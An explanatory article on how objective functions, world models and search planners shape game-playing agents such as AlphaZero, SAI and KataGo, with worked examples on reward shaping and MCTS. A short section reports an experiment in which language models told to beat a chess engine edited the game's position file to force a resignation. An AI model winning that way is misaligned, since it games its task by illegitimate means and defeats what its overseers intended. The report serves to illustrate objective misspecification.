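# Objective functions, world models and planning in systems such as AlphaZero

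## The three parts of a planning agent

A planning agent chooses an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of the actions available to it. It has three parts. An objective function scores each outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. A model predicts what follows from an action. A planner uses the model to compare possible futures and picks the action whose future scores highest. Game-playing programs are among the oldest examples, and the best-known recent one is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave one learning algorithm little more than the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours of playing against itself.

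A planning agent's behavior depends on its objective, model and planner together. AlphaZero scores wins above losses, but so does every other chess program, and they play very differently, so the objective alone can't explain why AlphaZero chooses a particular move. A fault in any of the three parts can produce the same bad move.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses a numerical reward to improve its decisions. The system, called an agent, interacts with an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward. A policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. In a board game, the state is the position, an action is a move, and the reward is the score of the finished game.

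A state has to contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. A chess diagram leaves out a little of this, because two games can have identical diagrams but differ in whether castling is still legal. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) therefore defined a position to include whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's input includes similar additional information.

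The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One way to read the discount is as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole interaction ends there. Where the task is sure to finish, γ can simply be 1.

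Since the future is usually uncertain, the agent needs an average. The value function gives the expected return from a state s when the agent follows a policy π:

Vπ(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, π ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The return has a convenient property: it equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. It follows that the value of a state under the best possible policy, V⋆, obeys the one-step Bellman equation:

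V⋆(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γ E[ V⋆(s′) ] )

R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. If the values of the next states are known, the equation lets an agent compare single steps instead of whole futures. It also contains all three parts of the agent. R and γ belong to the objective, the probabilities of the various s′ are the model, and the planner finds the maximum.

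Most of this machinery is unnecessary for chess and Go. As Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, γ is 1, every reward before the end is 0, and each move leads to exactly one position. The remaining rule passes scores backwards from finished games, taking the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

### Objective, model and planner in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's objective is to maximise its expected score, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, maximised the probability of winning, which is equivalent in a game without draws. The two objectives can differ in chess, where draws are possible. Suppose a player can choose between a guaranteed draw and a risky line that wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. The draw is better under AlphaZero's objective because its expected score is 0, compared with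 −0.2 for the risky line. If only the probability of winning counted, the risky line would be better, because it wins 40% of the time and the draw never does.

AlphaZero's model is the exact rules of the game. During its search, AlphaZero uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to recognise when a game has ended. The same code also scores the ending, although scoring is strictly part of the objective. The model is never wrong about the board, but it doesn't predict which legal move the opponent will choose. The search uses the same neural network to choose moves for both sides, so AlphaZero in effect plans against a copy of itself. It would make the same calculations even if its opponent were known to fall for a particular trap.

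The planner is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one simulated line at a time. In training, Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move. Few of those lines get near the end of a game, so the search relies on the evaluation network to judge unfinished positions. The network outputs a probability for each move, which guides the choice of moves to explore, and a value, which estimates the game's final result.

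The network's value is easy to confuse with the objective because both assign numbers to positions. The rules of chess fix the objective, while the value is a learned estimate of the final score and can be wrong. A network that overrates a certain kind of attack will make AlphaZero lose games, even though the objective still scores a win as +1. When looking for faults, it makes more sense to count the network as an aid to the planner.

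### A choice between A and B

A much smaller example shows how the parts trade off. An agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives no immediate reward, but at the next step it gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing.

An agent that maximises expected total reward, without discounting, picks B. The state after B is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, while A scores 1. The examples that follow change one part of the agent at a time and keep the other two fixed.

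| Part changed | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Objective: probability of ending with at least 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Model: chance of the 3 set at 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| Planner: looks only one step ahead | 1 | 0 | A |

Someone who sees the agent take A cannot tell whether it is cautious, misinformed or short-sighted. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change its behaviour. More computing time corrects the agent that looks one step ahead, but the agent with the wrong probability will still arrive at 0.6. The cautious agent isn't making a mistake by its own standard.

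The three parts are also less separate than they appear in the table. With a discount factor γ, B is worth 1.5γ, so the agent chooses A if γ is below two thirds. At γ = 0, A scores 1 and B scores 0, the same as for the agent that looks one step ahead, although the discount is part of the objective and search depth is part of the planner. A one-step planner can also choose correctly if its value function scores the state after B at 1.5. If that function wrongly gives 0.6, the agent behaves as though its world model were wrong. AlphaZero also depends on a value function for most of a game, because its search stops far short of the end and its network evaluates the positions where the search stops.

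More observations can help tell the three agents apart if they are well chosen. If the prize rises from 3 to 6, the agent with the wrong probability switches to B, which now has an expected value of 1.2 by its estimate, against 1 for A. The cautious and short-sighted agents stay with A. If the prize is still 3 but is paid immediately, only the short-sighted agent switches. These two variations are enough because there are only three candidates, each with a single fault, which isn't guaranteed with real agents.

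Psychologists have run into this difficulty with people. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes planning as an internal, inherently unobservable process that researchers mostly infer by fitting computational models to people's choices. Its main example is the two-step task. A participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to one second stage and occasionally to another, then makes a second choice and may receive money. Someone who plans with a model will treat a reward differently if it came by the rare route, while someone using model-free learning will just repeat whatever was rewarded. The original experiment found a mixture of the two. Later researchers argued that sophisticated model-free learning can look like planning, and that planning with mistaken assumptions about the task, which corresponds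 to the wrong-model row of the table, can look model-free.

Reward can also shape an agent that has no planner, by strengthening the policies that earned more reward during training. Fitness, the score an evolutionary algorithm gives a whole candidate, can do the same by determining which candidates are copied.

### From Shannon to AlphaZero

The three parts are already separate in Shannon's 1950 paper. He began with an exact objective that scores a won position +1, a drawn one 0 and a lost one −1. In principle, a machine could find a position's score by following every line of play to its end. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated that there were 10¹²⁰ lines. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

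So he replaced the exact score with an approximate one. It adds up material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The program looks a few moves ahead, applies this formula to the positions it reaches, and assumes the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program.

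Shannon split the work into subprograms. One makes a move on the board and seven others list the legal moves; together they are the model. Another computes the score, and a master program does the maximising and minimising. With the model alone, the machine plays legal moves at random. Shannon tried a few games against that strategy and could generally give checkmate in four or five moves. He noted that changing the coefficients of the score changes the machine's style of play, and changing the depth of calculation changes its strength. He thought its chief weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes.

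Arthur Samuel addressed that weakness in his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. His program looked ahead much as Shannon's would have, but it could adjust the weights in its scoring formula from experience, including games against itself. It could learn to play better checkers than Samuel in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

Samuel fixed the sign of the most important term, the difference in pieces, instead of having the program learn it. He regarded this as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning only makes it better at giving pieces away. This is an early and clear case of a competent planner with the wrong objective.

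Samuel also ran into a subtler problem. With two kings against one, nearly every move still leads to a win eventually, so a program that scores all wins alike has no basis for choosing moves that make progress. He fixed this by shrinking the score slightly toward zero for each step of look-ahead. The program then favors quick wins and slow losses, which is the same effect a discount factor has.

For several decades most progress came from faster search and better scoring formulas. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, kept Shannon's basic design and evaluated 200 million positions a second. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon had already reached world-class play in 1992 with a neural network that learned from self-play, helped by a simple search. The chess approach worked poorly in Go because nobody found a formula that judged positions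 both quickly and well. MCTS, introduced in 2006, improved Go programs a great deal, and DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with deep neural networks. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. AlphaZero used neither human games nor the handcrafted formula that chess programs had relied on since Shannon. It lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, while searching about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

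The objective and the model changed little over this history. AlphaZero has the same objective that Shannon described, and its model is still the rules of chess. Nearly all the progress was in the planner and the evaluation that guides it. Plaat calls the traditional design "search-eval", after its search and evaluation functions. The name leaves out the model, which is reasonable for board games because their rules are already known. Outside board games, the model is often the hardest part to get.

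### AIXI, the idealised case

AIXI, a mathematical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000, shows what the three parts could look like with no limit on computation. Its objective is the total reward it receives over a fixed lifetime. Instead of a single model, it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. Its planner considers every possible sequence of actions and observations up to the end of its lifetime, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

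Suppose AIXI must choose between A and B and, for simplicity, that only two hypotheses remain, one putting the chance of the prize at 0.5 and the other at 0.2. If they have equal weight, the combined chance is 0.35 and B scores 1.05, slightly more than A. If the program for the 0.2 hypothesis is one bit shorter, that hypothesis gets twice the weight of the other. The combined chance then falls to 0.3, B scores 0.9, and AIXI chooses A.

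Program length depends on the programming language, and the theory gives no way to choose the right one. So even an agent with unlimited computation can choose badly because of its starting assumptions about the world. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that an important kind of optimality AIXI had seemed to have is subjective for this kind of reason.

Shannon's perfect chess machine would need a finite but impractically long time, whereas no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, however long it runs. One approximation of AIXI restricts the class of models and samples futures with a Monte Carlo search. It has had some success at simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

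## Writing the objective

Even when a game's rules are fixed, the designer has to choose what the objective measures. A game of Go ends with a winner and a margin in points, and the objective can use either or both. The designer also has to decide what a draw is worth, whether a quick win scores higher than a slow one, and whether to reward the agent for progress before the game ends.

### Winning, or winning by more

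In Go, each player scores a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround at the end of the game. White also gets bonus points, called komi, for moving second. The usual komi is 7.5, and the half point rules out ties. AlphaZero's objective depends only on who has more points, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by 50.5.

Once they are ahead, programs with this objective give away points that a careful human would keep, and they often win by tiny margins. Go experts noticed both patterns in AlphaGo's published games, and *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) attributed them to the win-or-lose reward. In one of the paper's test positions, on a 7×7 board, White wins with any move, even a pass, but only one move wins by the full 14.5 points. If only winning counts, all the moves tie, and the choice depends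 on whatever else guides the search, such as the network's move probabilities. That was usually enough in this easy position, where the networks found the best move more than 90% of the time. In three of the five positions tested, though, they found the best move more often when points counted too.

This can happen even when moves aren't exactly tied. Suppose a program's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its expected lead in points. With a lead of 10, it wins 99.995% of the time. A careless move that loses 3 points lowers this to 99.9%, a drop so small that an equally small error in the network's estimate can hide it. A follow-up paper, *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), compares this to vanishing gradients, a problem in training neural networks where a curve is so flat that an improvement is hard to detect.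 A program that is far behind has the same trouble, because all its moves look about equally hopeless. This matters most in handicap games, where the stronger player starts at a disadvantage.

Since about 2006, the strongest programs have mostly avoided the alternative of maximising the expected margin, because it tends to make them lose more games. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and loses by half a point otherwise, for an expected margin of 0.4 points. Another wins by 40 points 20% of the time and loses by 5 otherwise, for an expected margin of 4 points. A program that maximises the margin picks the second move and loses four games out of five. Morandin and colleagues also expected a pure points reward to make training unstable, because a single point can change the winner.

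### How SAI and KataGo count points

SAI is Morandin and colleagues' attempt to get the benefits of both objectives. AlphaZero's network gives one number for the likely result. SAI's network gives two, α and β, and from these the program can work out its chance of winning with any number x of bonus points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead on the board, and β is higher when that lead is more settled. In an ordinary game, x is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The program finds its chance of winning with n points to spare by subtracting n from x.

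During a search, SAI can use this to penalise itself. In the example above, a penalty of 10 points makes the leading position look even. With that penalty, the careful move has a 50% chance of winning and the careless one 5%, so the search can easily tell them apart. Two settings, λ and μ, determine the range of penalties over which the search averages. When both are 0, there is no penalty and SAI plays only to win, and when both are 1, it treats every position as even and plays for every point. If SAI is behind, the penalty becomes a bonus. SAI calculates the range from the position actually on the board, so a blunder in a line it is searching can't earn it a bonus.

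In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2020) tried several settings on a 9×9 board while keeping the networks the same. The table gives averages for three strong networks playing White. SAI applied the penalties only when it estimated its chance of winning to be over 50%.

| Setting (λ, μ) | Wins against a weaker network | Average winning margin | Wins against itself | Average winning margin |
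|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (win only) | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| 0.5, 0 | 97.7% | 17.7 | 64.2% | 17.5 |
| 1, 0 | 95.5% | 24.2 | 60.8% | 18.7 |
| 1, 0.5 | 90.7% | 36.2 | 52.5% | 22.4 |

Against the weaker network, which still played better than a strong amateur, the first step added ten points to the average win without measurably reducing the number of wins. Against an equal opponent, the program won 5 fewer games in 100 with the same step and almost 17 fewer with the greediest setting. So the old worry about playing for points was justified, but how many wins the program gives up depends a lot on the opponent and on how aggressively it plays for points.

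Two strong amateurs also reviewed 40 games without knowing which program had won each one. SAI, with λ at 1 and μ at 0, had won 20 of them, and Leela Zero, a win-only program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, had won the other 20 against the same weak opponent. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points, and the reviewers found no suboptimal moves in 18 of its games. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points, and they found none in 11 of its games. Yet Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI. The two programs had different networks, so only the table isolates the effect of the objective, but the match shows that a program can play moves that look suboptimal and still be much the stronger player.

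Results were mixed when the program started far behind. In one severe handicap setting, raising λ to 0.5 increased the win rates of two of the three networks from under 5% to 12% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference to the third. For matches against human experts, Morandin and colleagues set both parameters to 0 because they mainly wanted to win. SAI beat a Japanese professional in all three games of one match. The researchers noticed some suboptimal moves in the games against humans, as one would expect from that setting.

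KataGo, an open-source program for the full 19×19 board, puts points directly into the objective. It learned with far less computing than earlier programs of its kind, though opponents trained to exploit it have since beaten it. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its utility for a final margin of x points as

U(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards a larger margin in points. Its weight c was 0.5 at the start of training and 0.4 after two days. The width of the board is b. The arctangent is steep near x₀ and flattens out on both sides, so the second term stays between −c and +c. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network expects, so that the curve is steep around the likely final margin. If x₀ stayed at 0, a program 60 points ahead on a full-size board would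 get only about a tenth as much utility from one more point as it would if the score were level.

Suppose KataGo can win by 20 points for certain, or try for 30 and risk losing by half a point. Under this objective, with x₀ at 20 and c at 0.5, the sure win is worth 1, the bigger win 1.154 and the loss −1.262, so the gamble is better if the risk of losing is below about 6%. A program that maximises only its chance of winning would accept no risk, and one that maximises the expected margin would accept almost 33%.

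The final margin isn't known during the search, so KataGo's network predicts a mean and a variance for it, and the search averages the points term over a bell curve with those values. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap, not to win more even games. He tested many of KataGo's features by training versions without them, but he didn't do this for the points term, so SAI gives better evidence of how counting points affects play.

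### Draws and delay

The score for a draw determines how much risk a program will take to avoid one. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw D, a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses is better than a sure draw when 2p − 1 is greater than D. With AlphaZero's halfway score of 0, the gamble needs a chance of winning above 50%. In football leagues that give 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the threshold is only a third. The halfway score makes sense when only the final result matters and a draw is half as good as a win. In a tournament where only first place counts, it may make the program too cautious.

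Designers can also avoid draws by changing the rules, but this has side effects. In 7×7 Go, a komi of 9 gives a draw with perfect play. Morandin and colleagues set it to 9.5 to avoid draws, which means White wins with perfect play. Once their networks had nearly mastered playing White, they tended to get worse at random when playing Black. Black had no sound way to win, so training kept rewarding any trick that happened to work. The researchers eventually measured a network's strength only by its games as White.

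The designer must also choose how much to discount delayed rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 gives the agent a reason to hurry and keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end, but it can also change which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and γ is 0.99. A certain win after 100 moves is worth 0.37, while a coin flip that settles the game after 10 moves is worth 0.45, so the agent takes the coin flip. With γ at 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.50, and the agent takes the certain win. If a loss scores −1, as in AlphaZero, the coin flip is worth 0 for any γ, so the agent takes the certain win, at least in this example.

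If the aim is just to stop the agent from wasting time, a small penalty for every step is often safer than a discount. With a penalty of 0.001 per move, the certain win is worth 0.90 and the coin flip 0.49. KataGo uses an even narrower fix, a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score, so the game ends a little sooner. A discount makes more sense when later rewards really are less valuable, for example because a robot may break down before it reaches them.

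### Paying for progress

Many tasks give no reward until the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it. A common remedy, called reward shaping, is to add smaller rewards for progress, but these can easily change what the agent learns to do.

A racing agent might receive a reward of 10 for finishing a course. To help it learn, the designer adds a reward of 1 each time it passes a checkpoint. Three checkpoints lie on a loop near the start, with the last on the starting line. The finish is on a separate road, and reaching it takes all the time allowed, which is also enough for four laps of the loop. Four laps give a total reward of 12, so the best policy is to keep circling and never finish. An agent that does this is planning well for the objective it was given, which includes checkpoint rewards the designer meant only as hints.

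*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles to collect its shaping reward instead of riding to its goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot soccer player, whose rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than its reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

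F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. Suppose the potential is 0 at the starting line, 1 at the first checkpoint and 2 at the second, and γ is 1. A lap then gives rewards of 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero. Four laps therefore also earn zero, and finishing still earns 10.

This works for any course and any potential. The sum adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, and these terms cancel even with discounting. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same adjustment, so their ranking doesn't change. It is easy to forget that the potential must be 0 at the end. If Φ counts all the checkpoints passed so far and the agent keeps that count when time runs out, four laps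 earn 12 again.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: if a shaping reward doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment. Designers who know more about the environment have more freedom in choosing a shaping reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes to a reward that don't change the best policies.

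Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can help an agent that doesn't look far ahead choose well. In the earlier choice between A, which gives a reward of 1 now, and B, which leads to a 50% chance of 3, the agent that looked only one step ahead chose A. If the state after B has a potential of 1.5 and there is no discount, B immediately gives a reward of 1.5, so this agent chooses B. The next step subtracts that 1.5, so an agent that looks all the way ahead still values B at 1.5 in total. If the designer wrongly sets the potential to 0.6, the short-sighted agent chooses A again, but the agent that looks all the way ahead still chooses B.

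A potential works like a first guess at the value function. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard learning algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates already include the potential. This is a good reason to use potentials where possible, since a bad guess slows learning but doesn't change the goal. But some advice, especially about how to act rather than which states to reach, is hard to write as a potential.

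### Scoring well in the wrong way

An objective can also go wrong without shaping rewards. In February 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported an experiment in which it told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the position so that the engine was hopelessly behind, and the engine resigned.

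The objective here was an instruction rather than a training reward, but the mistake is familiar. Everyone involved assumed that winning meant winning by legal moves, but nothing enforced this. AlphaZero has much the same objective but can't win illegally, because legal moves are its only actions. An objective that works well with a narrow set of actions may therefore need rewriting when the agent can do more. A separate problem is that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

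### What a summed reward can express

All the objectives so far are sums of numbers. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Two groups of researchers have tried to define that.

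*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer cannot always convey a task to a learning agent through Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on what came before. This holds whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole sequences of events. For example, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

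A smaller example shows why. An agent visits two rooms in turn and presses a left or a right button in each. Alice wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which comes first. If left-right and right-left are both best, they must earn the same total, M. Together they use each button once in each room, and so do left-left and right-right, so the totals for those two must also add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M, and the agent has no reason to avoid them.

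Including the first button pressed in the state fixes this, because the reward in the second room can then depend on it. Many apparent limits of reward have the same cause, so a builder who runs into one should first check whether the state omits something the task depends on.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a small, fully known environment and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on tasks defined by random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer tasks a reward could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them, so whoever writes the reward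 needs to know which environment the agent will act in.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences instead. They took a goal to be a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and asked when maximising a summed reward gives the same preferences. Their answer is that five conditions have to hold:

- For any two options, the goal either prefers one or is indifferent.
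- Preferences don't run in circles.
- If X is better than Y, then a coin flip between X and Z is better than the same coin flip between Y and Z, however the coin is weighted.
- If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which can depend on the step.

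The first four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each whole history can be given a number that represents the preferences. A designer could then reward the agent at every step with the change in that number, but calculating that change might require a record of the entire past. The fifth condition removes this need, and the factor in it is the discount. The two-room task violates the fifth condition because pressing left first reverses which button is better next, and no factor from 0 to 1 can produce that reversal.

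Some ordinary goals don't meet these conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan X delivers 5 parcels for 10 units and plan Y delivers 8 for 14, so X is better because Y breaks the limit. Plan Z delivers 2 parcels for 4 units. Mixed half and half with Z, X delivers 3.5 parcels for 7 units and Y delivers 5 for 9. Both mixes are within the limit, so the one with Y is better, which breaks the third condition.

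Risk aversion can also be hard to express as a reward, though this is often fixable. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its objective penalises variation in the total heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that ignores the past can't produce this behaviour unless the state records what the agent first received. The cautious agent in the choice between A and B is an easier case. It maximises the chance of ending with at least 1, and a reward of 1 for every such ending expresses that exactly.

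Other critics object to using a single number at all. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to a paper by David Silver, Sutton and others which argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and disputes their view that one number can stand in for several objectives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues' own example is an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer can give it a single reward, but only by deciding how many minutes a given risk of a crash is worth. The taxi will make such trade-offs anyway, since it has to do something at every junction, and writing them down at least lets people check them.

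One simple objective in Go is to maximise the chance of winning and use points only to break ties, but no summed reward can express it exactly. Under this objective, a sure win by 20 is better than a sure win by 10, which is better than a loss. The fourth condition requires some gamble between the 20-point win and the loss to be exactly as good as the 10-point win. No such gamble exists, because any chance of losing makes it worse than the sure 10-point win. KataGo's formula must instead accept some risk of losing in exchange for points, up to 6% for 10 points in the earlier example. A smaller c reduces that risk, but if c is too small, the value of a point is again too small to distinguish from the network's errors.

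## Choosing an action by search

A program that uses the rules of a game as its model can work out where any sequence of moves leads, but it only has time to examine a tiny fraction of them. With Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, two by each side. The planner has to pick the sequences worth examining and then use the results to choose a move. AlphaZero does this with Monte Carlo tree search, whereas the leading chess programs before it used alpha-beta search.

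### One simulation

MCTS keeps its results in a tree. The root is the current position on the board, and each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position. AlphaZero's version comes from AlphaGo Zero, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes in detail.

Each simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

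V + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

- V is the average value that earlier simulations found for the move, from the viewpoint of the player making it.
- P is the prior, the probability that the network gives the move.
- N is the number of earlier simulations that went through the move.
- ΣN is the sum of N over all the moves in the same position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Wu used 1.1 in KataGo.

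V is higher for moves that have done well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high prior probability but the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, and each visit to an alternative raises it a little, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero.

Selection ends at a position the search hasn't evaluated yet. The program expands the tree there by adding the legal moves, each with N = 0. One call to the network gives the priors for these moves and a value v, between −1 and 1, for the position. If the game is over, the program uses the score set by the rules as v instead. In the last step, backup, the program returns along the path to the root, adds 1 to each N and updates each average with v. It flips the sign of v at each level because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

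After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, because a move tried only once or twice can have a high average by luck. In training games, where variety is useful, the program can instead choose at random, with probabilities proportional to N^(1/T), where N is a move's visit count and the "temperature" T controls how random the choice is. If two moves have 2 and 4 visits, T = 1 gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and T = 0.5 gives 1/5 and 4/5. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays and reuses it in the next search.

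### Six simulations, step by step

Suppose the network gives a knight move a prior of 0.5, a bishop move 0.4 and a pawn move 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that any visit to a given move returns the same value: 0 for the knight move, 0.4 for the bishop move and −0.2 for the pawn move. The constant c is 1.1, and V is 0 for a move that has not been visited. The table shows each move's score just before the program chooses.

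| Simulation | Knight | Bishop | Pawn | Choice | Visits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Knight | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.440 | 0.110 | Bishop | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.711 | 0.156 | Bishop | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.476 | 0.654 | 0.191 | Bishop | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.220 | Bishop | 1, 4, 0 |
| 6 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.246 | Knight | 2, 4, 0 |

In simulation 1, ΣN is 0, so every move scores 0 and the search picks the knight move because it has the highest prior. In simulation 2, the knight move scores 0 + 1.1 × 0.5 × √1 / 2 = 0.275. The bishop move has no visits yet, so its bonus isn't halved and it scores 1.1 × 0.4 × √1 / 1 = 0.44. The search picks the bishop move and gets a value of 0.4, which raises that move's score to 0.4 + 1.1 × 0.4 × √2 / 2 = 0.711 in simulation 3.

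The bishop move stays ahead for two more simulations while its bonus shrinks and the knight move's bonus grows. At simulation 6 the knight move scores 1.1 × 0.5 × √5 / 2 = 0.615, against 0.4 + 1.1 × 0.4 × √5 / 5 = 0.597 for the bishop move, so the search tries the knight move a second time. The final visit counts are 2, 4 and 0, so the program plays the bishop move even though the network gave the knight move a higher prior probability.

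If the values stayed the same, the pawn move would get its first visit in simulation 24, but in a real search the values change as the tree gets deeper. If the search found a strong reply to the bishop move, that move's average value would fall and the visits would go back to the knight move. AlphaZero's search can change course like this over a long run. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) follows one search from 100 to a million simulations. The search considered advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually played another pawn to d5.

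The value given to unvisited moves affects how many different moves the search tries. If it is 0 and the moves tried so far have values of about −0.5, untried moves look better and the search spreads out. If the moves tried so far have values of about 0.5, untried moves look worse and the search stays narrow. KataGo avoids this by starting from the average value of the current position and subtracting up to 0.2, depending on the total prior probability of the moves already tried. For board games, *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) uses the average value of the moves already tried, with one extra 0 included.

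### Where the objective enters

AlphaZero's search uses the objective directly only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. Most simulations stop much earlier, so the search mostly maximises the network's estimate of the objective.

Older versions of MCTS had the opposite problem. They had no network to judge a new position, so they played the game out with quick, partly random moves (a rollout) and backed up the result. The objective scored every rollout exactly, but the games were badly played. AlphaGo combined rollouts with a network's estimates, and AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts. Chess programs can also get exact results from endgame tables, which give the best move in every position with up to six pieces and in some with seven. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat could use these tables.

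Even when a simulation reaches the end of a game, MCTS averages its exact score with estimates from other simulations. If 5 of the 20 simulations through a move end in checkmate, scoring 1 each, and the other 15 return estimates of 0.2, the move's V is 0.4. The average rises only as the search sends more simulations down the winning line.

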